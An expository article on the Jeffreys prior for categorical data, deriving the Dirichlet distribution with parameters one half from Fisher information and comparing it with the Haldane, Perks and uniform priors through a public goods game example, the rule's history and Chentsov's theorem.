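# The Jeffreys prior for categorical data: the Dirichlet with parameters one half, and its critics

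## Category probabilities, the Dirichlet prior and pseudo-counts

In Bayesian statistics, the Jeffreys prior is a probability distribution that an analyst can adopt for an unknown quantity before seeing any data, when they have no particular information about it. It is named after Harold Jeffreys and comes from a general formula that applies to many kinds of data. For categorical data, where each observation falls into exactly one of a fixed list of categories (such as blood groups), the formula gives the Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to one half. Many statisticians consider this a sensible default, but others prefer a different parameter value, and some doubt that any single distribution can represent ignorance.

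A Bayesian analyst describes uncertainty about an unknown with a probability distribution, called the prior before the data are seen and the posterior afterwards. Bayes's theorem is used to update the prior to the posterior. The prior usually makes little difference to the posterior when there is plenty of data, but it can make a great deal of difference when there are only five observations.

In a public goods game, for example, each member of a group receives 10 units and decides how much to put into a common pool. The pool then grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share of it, whatever they put in. A player who cares only about money does best by giving nothing, while the group does best if everybody gives everything. *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (Pereda, 2024) models this game with donations limited to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units. In two of the model's four versions,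 the simulated players start from the Jeffreys prior when guessing how the others will choose.

### Unknown probabilities and observed counts

Number the categories from 1 to $k$ (here $k = 6$), and write $\theta_i$ for the probability that another player picks category $i$. One player's choice then follows a categorical distribution with probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$. The set of all vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three, and a five-dimensional analogue of the triangle for the six donations. At a corner of the simplex everybody gives the same amount, and at its centre each amount has probability 1/6. The player does not know which point describes the group, and the prior is a distribution over these points.

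Suppose the player sees $n$ choices, of which $n_i$ fall into category $i$. The counts follow a multinomial distribution:

$$P(n_1,\dots,n_k \mid \theta) = \frac{n!}{n_1!\cdots n_k!}\;\theta_1^{n_1}\cdots\theta_k^{n_k}$$

The fraction is the number of orders in which those counts could have occurred, and it does not involve $\theta$. If we fix the counts and let $\theta$ vary, the same expression becomes the likelihood, and we can drop the fraction as a constant, leaving only the product of powers. Bernard (2006) notes in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that this product is the same whether the observer decided in advance to watch $n$ players or kept watching until one category reached a target count.

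Reducing the data to counts discards their order, which is harmless only if the order carries no information. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that all sequences with the same counts are equally probable, so donations of 4, 4, 0, 6, 4 are as probable as 0, 4, 4, 4, 6. The assumption seems safe when players choose privately and simultaneously, but less so over many rounds. Pereda reports that contributions in repeated games tend to fall as players learn the consequences of their choices. When this happens, choices from the first and tenth rounds are not interchangeable.

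### The update, step by step

The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ for each category, and its density on the simplex is

$$p(\theta) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_1+\cdots+\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1)\cdots\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\;\theta_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots\theta_k^{\alpha_k-1}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and the fraction is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. With two categories this is the beta distribution. If every $\alpha_i$ equals 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat over the simplex. Equal parameters above 1 put more of the probability near the centre. Equal parameters below 1, such as Jeffreys's one half, make the density rise towards the edges, where at least one category has a probability close to zero.

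Updating takes very little work:

1. Start with the prior, which is proportional to $\prod_i \theta_i^{\alpha_i - 1}$.
2. Multiply by the likelihood, $\prod_i \theta_i^{n_i}$.
3. Add the exponents, which gives $\prod_i \theta_i^{n_i + \alpha_i - 1}$.
4. This has the form of a Dirichlet density again, now with parameters $\alpha_i + n_i$.

A prior that keeps its form in this way is conjugate to the likelihood. Without conjugacy the analyst would generally need numerical integration.

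The player cares about the next choice rather than about $\theta$ itself. If $\theta$ were known, the probability of category $i$ would simply be $\theta_i$. Since it is unknown, the player averages $\theta_i$ over the posterior. The mean of $\theta_i$ under a Dirichlet distribution is its own parameter divided by the sum of all of them, so, writing $A$ for $\alpha_1 + \cdots + \alpha_k$, the predictive probability is

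$$P(\text{next is } i \mid \text{counts}) = \frac{n_i + \alpha_i}{n + A}$$

The survey by Agresti and Hitchcock (2005), in *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis*, rearranges this as a weighted average:

$$\frac{n_i + \alpha_i}{n + A} = \frac{n}{n+A}\cdot\frac{n_i}{n} \;+\; \frac{A}{n+A}\cdot\frac{\alpha_i}{A}$$

The first term contains the observed proportion and the second contains the prior mean. Each $\alpha_i$ has the same effect as $\alpha_i$ earlier observations of category $i$, so it is called a pseudo-count. At one half the name describes only the arithmetic, since nobody can observe half a donation. The sum $A$ is the prior strength, which de Campos and Benavoli also call the equivalent sample size in *Inference with Multinomial Data*. If $m$ is the prior mean of $\theta_i$, its prior variance is $m(1-m)/(A+1)$, so a stronger prior with the same mean is narrower.

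The philosopher Rudolf Carnap derived the same formula from axioms for a logic of induction. He assumed certain symmetries and required predictions to approach the observed frequencies in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the probability that the next observation is of kind $j$ as $(s_j + \lambda/k)/(s + \lambda)$, after $s$ observations of which $s_j$ were of kind $j$. This is the Dirichlet prediction with equal pseudo-counts, and $\lambda$ is the prior strength. The axioms do not fix $\lambda$, and critics objected that any particular value would be arbitrary.

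### Four standard choices

The four best-known default priors are all symmetric, meaning that every category gets the same pseudo-count. The oldest sets it to 1. Bayes and Laplace used this uniform prior for two categories, and Agresti and Hitchcock trace the extension to more categories to De Morgan in 1847. J. B. S. Haldane proposed 0 in 1948 with genetics in mind, reasoning that a mutation rate is about as likely to lie between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ as between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. The actuary Wilfred Perks suggested $1/k$, and in *Some observations on inverse probability including a new indifference rule* (1947) he presented the underlying rule as a postulate that no one could prove. Jeffreys's rule gives 1/2.

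| Prior | Pseudo-count per category | Strength, k = 2 | Strength, k = 6 | Strength, k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perks | 1/k | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 500 |
| Uniform | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1000 |

The Perks and Jeffreys priors are the same for two categories but diverge as the number of categories grows. With a thousand categories and 100 real observations, the observed proportions get a weight of 100/101 under Perks's prior and 100/600 under Jeffreys's. The Haldane prior, the limit of Dirichlet distributions as all parameters go to zero, is improper because its density has an infinite integral. Bernard points out that the posterior is also improper as long as any category has a count of zero.

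Before any data are observed, all three proper priors give each amount in the donation game a predictive probability of 1/6. They differ in how concentrated $\theta_i$ is around 1/6. The standard deviation of $\theta_i$ is about 0.26 under Perks's prior, 0.19 under Jeffreys's and 0.14 under the uniform one.

The player now watches five others. One gives nothing, three give 4 units, one gives 6, and nobody gives 2, 8 or 10. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that the next player gives 4 is $(3 + 0.5)/(5 + 3) = 0.4375$, and the other probabilities are calculated the same way.

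| Prior | Weight on the data | P(next gives 4) | P(next gives 0), same for 6 | P(next gives 2), same for 8 and 10 | Expected donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane (limit) | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Perks | 0.833 | 0.528 | 0.194 | 0.028 | 3.83 |
| Jeffreys | 0.625 | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 4.13 |
| Uniform | 0.455 | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 4.36 |

The probabilities differ most, in relative terms, for the amounts that nobody chose. After the same five observations, the chance that the next player gives 8 or 10 is 1 in 18 under Perks's prior, 1 in 8 under Jeffreys's and 2 in 11 under the uniform prior. The expected donation also moves from the observed average of 3.6 towards 5, the midpoint of the scale, because every symmetric prior has its mean there. With 100 observations in the same proportions, most of these effects disappear, and the probability of a 4 is 0.600, 0.596,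 0.587 and 0.575, in the order of the table.

### Why "flat" is ambiguous

The traditional argument for the uniform prior is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, alternatives have equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one of them. Norton quotes this definition in *Problems for Probability*, along with Keynes's next remark, that the rule may lead to contradictions.

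The principle gives each of the six donations a probability of 1/6. Every proper symmetric prior does the same, so indifference among the donations is not enough to choose between pseudo-counts of one half and one. To get the uniform prior, the player has to be indifferent among the possible values of $\theta$, which lie on a continuous scale.

With only two categories, "gives nothing" and "gives something", let $\theta$ be the probability of the first. If $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it lies below 0.1 is 0.1. The player could equally well have asked about the probability that two other players, choosing independently, both give nothing, which is $\theta^2$. Someone who knows nothing about $\theta$ also knows nothing about $\theta^2$, so we could make $\theta^2$ uniform instead. Then the probability that $\theta$ lies below 0.1 is the probability that $\theta^2$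 lies below 0.01, which is 0.01. The same event is now ten times less probable, because a uniform density for $\theta^2$ gives $\theta$ a density of $2\theta$.

Philosophers know this as a version of Bertrand's paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot. A uniform distribution over side length gives 1/2, one over face area gives 1/4, and one over volume gives 1/8.

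For probabilities, the most common alternative scale is the log-odds, $\eta = \log[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, which runs over the whole real line. Duke University's *The Jeffreys Prior* works through an example in which a uniform prior on $\theta$ becomes the density $e^{\eta}/(1+e^{\eta})^2$ for $\eta$, which peaks at even odds. A flat prior on $\eta$ is the Haldane prior. The uniform and Haldane priors, two of the four standard choices, are therefore flat on different scales, and they give very different results when data are few.

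The uniform prior for six donations is flat over the simplex as a whole, but the distribution of any single $\theta_i$ is far from flat. The probability that $\theta_i$ is below 0.1 is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 0.41. The six shares cannot all be uniform between 0 and 1, because they sum to 1 and so must average 1/6.

R. A. Fisher used the objection about scales to argue against Bayesian inference in general. Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, agreed that if a parameter is unknown, so is any power of it. Physics has real examples. One can describe a substance by its density or by its reciprocal, the specific volume, and some experiments measure the charge of the electron while others measure a power of it. But Jeffreys rejected the conclusion. Earlier writers had assumed that the uniform distribution was essential to Laplace's theory, found that it failed, and declared prior probability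 to be nonsense, when they could have looked for a better prior.

For a quantity $v$ that can take any positive value, a density proportional to $1/v$ keeps its form if we replace $v$ by any power of $v$, so the analyst's choice of power does not matter. A probability is harder to handle because it also has an upper limit. Jeffreys considered applying the rule to the odds, $\theta/(1-\theta)$, which leads to Haldane's prior, but other transformations are equally justified and lead to different answers. Haldane's prior also "goes too far the other way", because under it a sample all of one type would make it certain that the whole population was of that type.

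*An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (Jeffreys, 1946) had already put forward the general remedy, a rule that computes the prior from the Fisher information. This information measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameter, and the rule leads to the same prior whichever scale the analyst works on. For two categories, that prior is the beta distribution with both parameters one half. It gives a probability of about 0.20 that $\theta$ lies below 0.1, whether the calculation starts from $\theta$ or from $\theta^2$. In his 1948 book, Jeffreys allowed that there was "something to be said for" this beta prior, but he went on using the uniform distribution for sampling problems in which no special value, such as 0 or 1, was under consideration.

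## How the rule gives one half

Jeffreys's rule has a single input, the Fisher information. Write $p(x\mid\theta)$ for the probability of an observation $x$ when the parameter has the value $\theta$. Statisticians call the derivative of its logarithm the score:

$$s(x,\theta) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x\mid\theta)$$

The score is the proportional change in the probability of $x$ per unit change in $\theta$. As $\theta$ rises, some outcomes become more probable and others less, and since the probabilities must still sum to one, the average score is zero. The Fisher information is the variance of the score:

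$$I(\theta) = E\left[s(x,\theta)^2\right]$$

When the Fisher information is large, even a slight change in $\theta$ visibly changes the data. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) instead defines it as minus the average second derivative of the log-likelihood, and notes that the two definitions agree.

With several parameters there is one score for each, and the information becomes a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $s_i s_j$. Jeffreys's rule is then

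$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$$

With one parameter, the determinant is just $I(\theta)$.

### Two categories

Take again the players who give nothing, with probability $\theta$, and those who give something. The log-probability of an observation is $\log\theta$ in the first case and $\log(1-\theta)$ in the second, so the score is $1/\theta$ or $-1/(1-\theta)$. If only one player in a hundred gives nothing, meeting one produces a score of 100. Averaging the squares gives

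$$I(\theta) = \theta\cdot\frac{1}{\theta^2} + (1-\theta)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\theta)^2} = \frac{1}{\theta}+\frac{1}{1-\theta} = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

This is 4 at $\theta = 0.5$, about 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01. Its square root is $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. The exponents in a beta density are the parameters minus 1, so both parameters are one half. The integral from 0 to 1 is $\pi$, which makes the full density

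$$p(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

Another name for this distribution is the arcsine law, because the probability that $\theta$ lies below $t$ is $(2/\pi)\arcsin\sqrt{t}$.

The half comes from the square root in Jeffreys' rule. The information has exponents of $-1$, and a prior proportional to it would be Haldane's. The rule takes the square root because a change of scale multiplies a density by a derivative and the information by the square of that derivative.

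### Any number of categories

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, call the rule optimal from many perspectives for regular models with one parameter, like the one above, but report problems when there are several parameters. Nobody disputes the algebra, though, and it holds for any $k$.

Only $k-1$ of the probabilities are free, since $\theta_k = 1 - \theta_1 - \cdots - \theta_{k-1}$. Raising $\theta_i$ by a little therefore lowers $\theta_k$ by the same amount. The score for $\theta_i$ is $1/\theta_i$ if the observation falls into category $i$, $-1/\theta_k$ if it falls into category $k$, and 0 otherwise. For two different parameters $i$ and $j$, both scores are non-zero only when the observation falls into category $k$, and the average of their product is $\theta_k \cdot 1/\theta_k^2 = 1/\theta_k$. For a single parameter, category $i$ adds $\theta_i\cdot 1/\theta_i^2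 = 1/\theta_i$. So

$$I_{ij}(\theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\theta_i}+\dfrac{1}{\theta_k} & \text{if } i=j \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{\theta_k} & \text{if } i\neq j \end{cases}$$

For three categories we can multiply out the determinant directly:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\theta_1}+\frac{1}{\theta_3}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\theta_2}+\frac{1}{\theta_3}\right)-\frac{1}{\theta_3^2} = \frac{\theta_3+\theta_2+\theta_1}{\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3} = \frac{1}{\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3}$$

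The general case takes a few column operations:

1. Multiply each column $j$ by $\theta_j$. This multiplies the determinant by $\theta_1\cdots\theta_{k-1}$. The entries are now $\theta_j/\theta_k$, plus 1 on the diagonal.
2. Every row now has the same sum, $1 + (1-\theta_k)/\theta_k = 1/\theta_k$. Add all the other columns to the first, so that each entry of the first column is $1/\theta_k$.
3. Take the factor $1/\theta_k$ out of the first column, which leaves a column of ones.
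4. Subtract $\theta_j/\theta_k$ times the first column from each later column $j$. All that remains of those columns is the 1 on the diagonal.

The matrix is now triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1. Putting back the factors from steps 1 and 3 gives

$$\det I(\theta) = \frac{1}{\theta_1\theta_2\cdots\theta_k}$$

The answer treats all $k$ categories alike, even though the calculation singled out the last one. Its square root is $\prod_i \theta_i^{-1/2}$, which is a Dirichlet density with every parameter equal to one half. Since $\Gamma(1/2) = \sqrt{\pi}$, the normalised prior is

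$$p(\theta) = \frac{\Gamma(k/2)}{\pi^{k/2}}\;\theta_1^{-1/2}\cdots\theta_k^{-1/2}$$

For the six donations the constant is $2/\pi^3$, or about 0.065.

The calculation so far used the information in one observation. With $n$ independent observations, the log-probabilities add, so the scores add too, and so do their variances and covariances. The matrix becomes $n\,I(\theta)$, and its determinant gains a factor of $n^{k-1}$. That factor does not involve $\theta$, so it disappears when we normalise. A player who expects to watch five others therefore starts from the same prior as one who expects to watch five hundred.

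The posterior is proportional to $\prod_i\theta_i^{n_i-1/2}$. *Cognitive Constructivism* describes this as discounting half an observation of each kind, while the flat prior discounts none. The discount applies to the posterior's peak, which depends on $n_i - 1/2$ when every category has at least one observation. The posterior mean depends on $n_i + 1/2$, so the same prior can also be described as adding a pseudo-count of one half to each category.

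### The prior as a uniform distribution on a sphere

The determinant also has a geometrical meaning, which comes from asking how hard it is to tell two distributions apart. *Playing it safe* (2023) derives the same Dirichlet prior this way, from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the data, when the data come from the first of them. For $n$ categorical observations and two probability vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$, it equals

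$$n\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\left(\log\theta_i - \log\theta_i'\right) \;\approx\; \frac{n}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\theta_i}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the small difference between $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$. If we eliminate $\delta_k$, the coefficients of the last sum are the entries of the Fisher information matrix. We can therefore treat $\sum_i\delta_i^2/\theta_i$ as a squared distance between neighbouring distributions. Two pairs of neighbours are equally distinguishable if the same distance separates them, because an observer then needs about as many observations to tell one pair apart as the other.

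The distance becomes an ordinary one if we replace each probability by its square root. Let $\phi_i = \sqrt{\theta_i}$. The squares of the $\phi_i$ sum to one, so the point $(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k)$ lies on a sphere of radius 1, in the part where no coordinate is negative. For two categories this is a quarter of a circle, and for three it is an eighth of the surface of a ball. A small change $\delta_i$ in $\theta_i$ changes $\phi_i$ by about $\delta_i/(2\sqrt{\theta_i})$, so

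$$\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\theta_i} \approx 4\sum_i(\text{change in }\phi_i)^2$$

Apart from the factor of 4, this is the usual squared distance between two nearby points on the sphere. Using a sphere of radius 2 removes the factor. *A priori Probabilities of Separable Quantum States* reports this version for three categories, citing the statistician Robert Kass.

When a matrix defines squared lengths, the square root of its determinant converts a small volume in the original coordinates into the volume that those lengths imply. A density proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$ therefore gives equal probability to equal areas of the sphere. *On the minmax regret for statistical manifolds* (2020) describes the Jeffreys prior as the uniform distribution for a statistical model in this sense. Duke University's notes add that the prior is not uniform under Euclidean geometry, which we use when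 we draw the simplex as a flat triangle.

The area also gives the constant in the density. The unit sphere in $k$ dimensions has area $2\pi^{k/2}/\Gamma(k/2)$, and the part with no negative coordinates is $1/2^k$ of it. Fisher lengths are twice ordinary lengths, and the surface has $k-1$ dimensions, so we multiply that part's area by $2^{k-1}$. The result is $\pi^{k/2}/\Gamma(k/2)$, and the constant is its reciprocal.

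The sphere helps show why the density is highest near the edges. With two categories, let $\theta = \sin^2 a$, where the angle $a$ runs from 0 to 90 degrees along the quarter circle. The prior is uniform in $a$, so each 10-degree stretch has probability 1/9. The stretch from 40 to 50 degrees covers values of $\theta$ from 0.413 to 0.587, while the stretch from 0 to 10 degrees covers only 0 to 0.030. The second range has the same probability in less than a fifth of the width, so its average density is more than five times as high.

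Differences in $\theta$ are easier to detect near 0 or 1 than near one half. With $n$ observations, the observed proportion has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which equals $1/(n\,I(\theta))$, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. If the two hypotheses are that 50% or 51% of players give nothing, it takes about 10,000 observations to put them two standard errors apart. Separating 1% from 2% by as much takes fewer than 600. The uniform prior gives these two intervals equal probability, while the Jeffreys prior gives the interval from 1% to 2% about four times as much as the interval from 50% to 51%.

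With six possible donations, the effect on rare choices is large. The probability that a particular amount, such as 10 units, has a $\theta_i$ below 0.01 is about 0.17 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.05 under the uniform prior. Neither prior gives any probability to $\theta_i = 0$, even though the Jeffreys density is infinite there.

This does not prove that the prior is neutral, because its evenness depends on how distance is measured. The sphere is the natural surface only if what matters is how well observations can separate one distribution from another. If distance is the plain difference between probabilities, the uniform prior spreads its weight just as evenly.

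### Where the rule came from

Jeffreys submitted the rule to the Royal Society in 1945, and the two referees, both mathematicians, were not enthusiastic. The Society's archive summarises their reports. Whittaker (1945), in *Referee's report by Edmund Taylor Whittaker*, could make no definite recommendation. He thought it disrespectful to submit a manuscript with so many deletions and additions. The work did not greatly impress him, though he admitted he did not know the subject well enough. Aitken (1945), in *Referee's report by Alexander Craig Aitken*, recommended publication. He found the mathematics sound enough, but said Jeffreys's point of view was too remote from his own for him to comment usefully, and promised not to let his prejudice stand in the way.

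Jeffreys published the paper in September 1946. In its abstract, he described a differential form that keeps its value under all transformations of the parameters, and offered it as a general rule for "a large class of estimation problems". The first edition of *Theory of Probability* had appeared in 1939, so the rule entered the book in the second edition, published in 1948.

Jeffreys began his derivation with measures of the discrepancy between two probability distributions. One was the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities, which is the squared straight-line distance between two points on the sphere. Another was a symmetrical version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small differences, both reduce to the same quadratic form, up to a constant factor. He took the square root of its determinant as the prior, without mentioning scores or Fisher's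 name. For a single "chance", his word for a probability such as $\theta$, he substituted $\theta=\sin^2 a$ and arrived at the arcsine law. He called the result interesting because there had already been hints that the uniform prior and Haldane's were both rather unsatisfactory, and that "something intermediate would be better". He then extended the result to many categories, with a parameter of one half for each.

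Perks reached a similar rule independently in 1947, as Jeffreys acknowledged, but only for a single parameter. Jeffreys set Perks's rule beside a suggestion from P. H. Diananda. The prior is proportional to how densely estimates from large samples cluster around the parameter's true value. For a proportion, this density is inversely proportional to the standard error, $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$, so the prior is the arcsine law.

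Perks and Jeffreys also applied the idea to a finite population, where the proportion can take only the values $0/N, 1/N, \dots, N/N$. In a footnote, Perks used the arcsine density at the intermediate values and split the remaining probability equally between the two extremes. Jeffreys treated the population as a sample from an unknown chance with the arcsine prior. For a population of ten players, the probability that all ten give something is then about 0.15 by Perks's method and 0.18 by Jeffreys's, against 0.09 if all eleven totals are equally probable.

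### Jeffreys's doubts about his own rule

In the preface to the 1948 edition, Jeffreys wrote that he was not satisfied that his rule was "the only such rule or even the best one". While discussing problems that combine unknown chances with other parameters, he also remarked that for categorical data it was "not obvious that there is any need" to consider transformations of the chances. He added that anyone who sees no such need can leave out the factor containing the square roots of the chances, which leaves a uniform prior on them.

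Jeffreys's book offers little support for the rule besides invariance. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, a reader's guide to the third edition of 1961, find no other motivation for the rule where he introduces it. If chances do not need an invariant rule, his remaining argument for one half is that it lies between two priors he disliked.

Two pages after the remark about transformations, Jeffreys wrote more bluntly that he saw no real ground for preferring any of "these rules" to the uniform distribution. The rules are three priors for a correlation coefficient, though out of context the sentence could be mistaken for a judgment on the prior for chances. Robert and colleagues quote it from the third edition in nearly the same words and in the same context. The sentence is still partly relevant to chances, because Jeffreys obtained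 one of the three priors by modelling a correlation as a chance and applying the arcsine law. He again objected to that prior because the need to consider transformations of a simple chance "is not obvious".

His practice in significance tests supports the same conclusion. To test whether a chance has a particular suggested value, Jeffreys gave that value a prior probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly between 0 and 1. If the suggested value is 1/2 and five players in a row give nothing, his formula gives odds of 16 to 3 that the chance is not 1/2. He thought such odds would interest a gambler but would hardly deserve more than a passing mention in a scientific paper. With the arcsine law in place of the uniform distribution, the odds would be 63 to 8, or nearly 8 to 1, because the arcsine law puts more probability near 0 and 1.

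In a test, the choice between the uniform prior and the arcsine law still matters with large samples. Jeffreys analysed W. F. R. Weldon's dice experiment, in which 106,602 of 315,672 throws gave a five or a six, slightly more than a third. Using the uniform prior, he found odds of about 1,600 to 1 in favour of a small bias. The arcsine law would reduce the odds to about 1,100 to 1, because its density near one third is only 0.67, compared with 1 for the uniform prior. More throws would leave the ratio between the two odds about the same, whereas in estimation the choice of prior would have stopped mattering well before 315,672 throws.

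The third edition left the question open, and Robert and colleagues report that it still contains the advice that for a chance "we may as well use the uniform distribution". In a passage on a wider family of distributions, Jeffreys gets the beta prior with parameters one half if he starts from the log-odds, which have no limits, and the uniform prior if he starts from the chance itself, which lies between 0 and 1.

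## What the invariance secures and what it does not

The proof that Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior on every scale needs little more than the chain rule.

### The proof

Let $\eta = h(\theta)$ be another parameter for the same model, where $h$ is smooth and either always rises or always falls. An observation has the same probability under both descriptions, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}\log p = \frac{d\theta}{d\eta}\cdot\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p$$

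Each score on the new scale is the old score times $d\theta/d\eta$. The Fisher information is the average squared score, so it picks up the square of that factor, and its root picks up the factor itself:

$$I_\eta = I_\theta\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\eta}\right)^2, \qquad \sqrt{I_\eta} = \sqrt{I_\theta}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\eta}\right|$$

Probability densities change in the same way. A short interval of width $d\eta$ corresponds to an interval of width $|d\theta/d\eta|\,d\eta$ on the old scale, and both must contain the same probability, so the density of $\eta$ is the density of $\theta$ times $|d\theta/d\eta|$. An analyst therefore gets the same prior by applying the rule to $\eta$ directly or by applying it to $\theta$ and converting the result. Duke University's notes give this argument for one parameter.

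With several parameters, the derivative becomes the Jacobian matrix $J$, whose entries are $\partial\theta_i/\partial\eta_j$. Each new score is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights from $J$, which gives

$$I_\eta = J^{\mathsf T} I_\theta\, J, \qquad \sqrt{\det I_\eta} = |\det J|\,\sqrt{\det I_\theta}$$

This is again how a density must transform, because $|\det J|$ is the factor by which the change of parameters stretches small volumes. This rule also explains why the Dirichlet result treats all $k$ categories alike, although the calculation left out $\theta_k$. Leaving out $\theta_1$ instead is another choice of parameters, with $|\det J| = 1$.

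We can check the result on the log-odds scale. If $\eta = \log[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, then $d\theta/d\eta = \theta(1-\theta)$ and the information is $\theta(1-\theta)$. The rule gives the density

$$p(\eta) = \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)} = \frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{e^{\eta/2}}{1+e^{\eta}}$$

A probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Integrating the density of $\eta$ up to $-\log 9$ gives $(2/\pi)\arctan(1/3)$, or 0.205. The arcsine law for $\theta$ gives $(2/\pi)\arcsin\sqrt{0.1}$, which is the same value because $\arctan(1/3) = \arcsin\sqrt{0.1}$.

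Jeffreys' rule gives the same distribution whichever parameterization it is applied to, but the shape of the density still depends on the scale. The Jeffreys prior is U-shaped when plotted against $\theta$, with its minimum at one half, and it has a single peak at even odds when plotted against the log-odds. An analyst could therefore describe the same prior as favouring either extreme probabilities or even odds.

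Invariance also does not mean that the prior contains no opinion. The prior gives a probability of 0.41 that $\theta$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and someone who has watched many such games might think that far too high. In the published dialogue *Non-informative priors do not exist*, Bernardo (1997) denies that the Jeffreys prior reflects a lack of knowledge, even though he would not seriously consider a proposal without invariance.

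### Other invariant rules

Other priors are invariant too, which weakens invariance as an argument for one half. Kass and Wasserman (1996) mention these priors in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, a review of the methods then available, and refer to work by J. A. Hartigan from 1964. They also describe how to construct some of them by starting with a different measure of the discrepancy between two distributions, turning it into a distance, and giving equal probability to equal volumes.

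Spreading the prior evenly with respect to distance gives the uniform prior when distance is the plain difference between probabilities. For two categories, the squared distance is then $2\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the change in $\theta$, and this does not depend on $\theta$ itself. On the log-odds scale, a small step $d\eta$ changes $\theta$ by $\theta(1-\theta)\,d\eta$, so the same rule gives a density proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is the uniform prior on $\theta$ expressed on that scale. An analyst who uses this distance therefore gets the uniform prior from any starting parameter, just as one who uses Fisher's distance always gets the Jeffreys prior.

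We can also construct a different invariant prior by multiplying the Jeffreys density by a quantity that depends only on the distribution and not on how we parametrise it, such as the probability that two players make the same choice. Reparametrisation invariance therefore rules out the naive use of flat densities but leaves infinitely many alternatives.

### What Chentsov's theorem adds

The choice of distance needs a separate justification, which a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov provides. Dowty (2017) summarises the original version in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*. When there are finitely many possible observations, the Fisher information gives the only Riemannian metric, up to a constant factor, that is invariant under all sufficient statistics. A Riemannian metric measures small distances by a quadratic formula that varies smoothly from point to point. A sufficient statistic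 is a summary of the data that loses no information about the parameter, such as the counts when order is irrelevant.

For categorical data, we can state the condition in terms of splitting a category. Suppose that whenever a player gives 4 units, the observer tosses a fair coin and records "4, heads" or "4, tails", making seven categories instead of six. The coin reveals nothing about the players, so two groups of players should be exactly as hard to tell apart as before.

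Fisher's distance passes this test. If the probability of a 4 is $\theta_i$ and differs between the groups by $\delta_i$, each new category has probability $\theta_i/2$ and difference $\delta_i/2$. Their combined contribution is

$$2\cdot\frac{(\delta_i/2)^2}{\theta_i/2} = \frac{\delta_i^2}{\theta_i}$$

which is what the single category contributed. Plain squared differences fail, because $\delta_i^2$ becomes $2(\delta_i/2)^2 = \delta_i^2/2$, so the coin appears to bring the two groups closer together.

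*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) includes a sketch of the proof, which we can fill in as follows:

1. At the centre of the simplex all categories are equally probable. If the order in which we list them does not matter, the squared distance there must be a constant times $\sum_i\delta_i^2$.
2. Take a distribution with rational probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Split the categories into three, two and one equal parts. The result is the centre of the simplex with six categories, where step 1 has already fixed the formula.
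3. Translating back to the three original categories gives a constant times $\sum_i\delta_i^2/\theta_i$. Splitting every category of a uniform distribution into equal parts shows that the constant is the same for every number of categories.
4. Continuity extends the formula to irrational probabilities.

The same paper distinguishes this condition from reparametrisation invariance. Every Riemannian metric transforms correctly when we change parameters, but only the further requirement about statistical transformations singles out Fisher's metric. This requirement also rules out the multiplying factor suggested above, since tossing the coin lowers the probability that two players fall into the same category.

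The original theorem needs a metric for every possible number of categories, and an analyst with a fixed set of six donations might object to that. Dowty's version needs only one model and repeated observations from it. He assumes that squared distances grow in proportion to the number of observations, and that distances do not change when we reduce a list of observations to averages, which for categorical data are the observed proportions. Under these assumptions and a mild continuity condition, Fisher's metric is again the only one possible. Dowty's proof uses the central limit theorem.

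These results concern distances. To get a prior, the analyst must also decide that regions of equal volume should get equal probability, which the theorem does not require. Someone could agree that Fisher's distance measures how easily two groups can be told apart and still have good reason to expect one group more than the other.

### Merging and splitting categories

The observer in the coin example knew the proportions of the split. When they are unknown, the Jeffreys prior changes with the number of categories.

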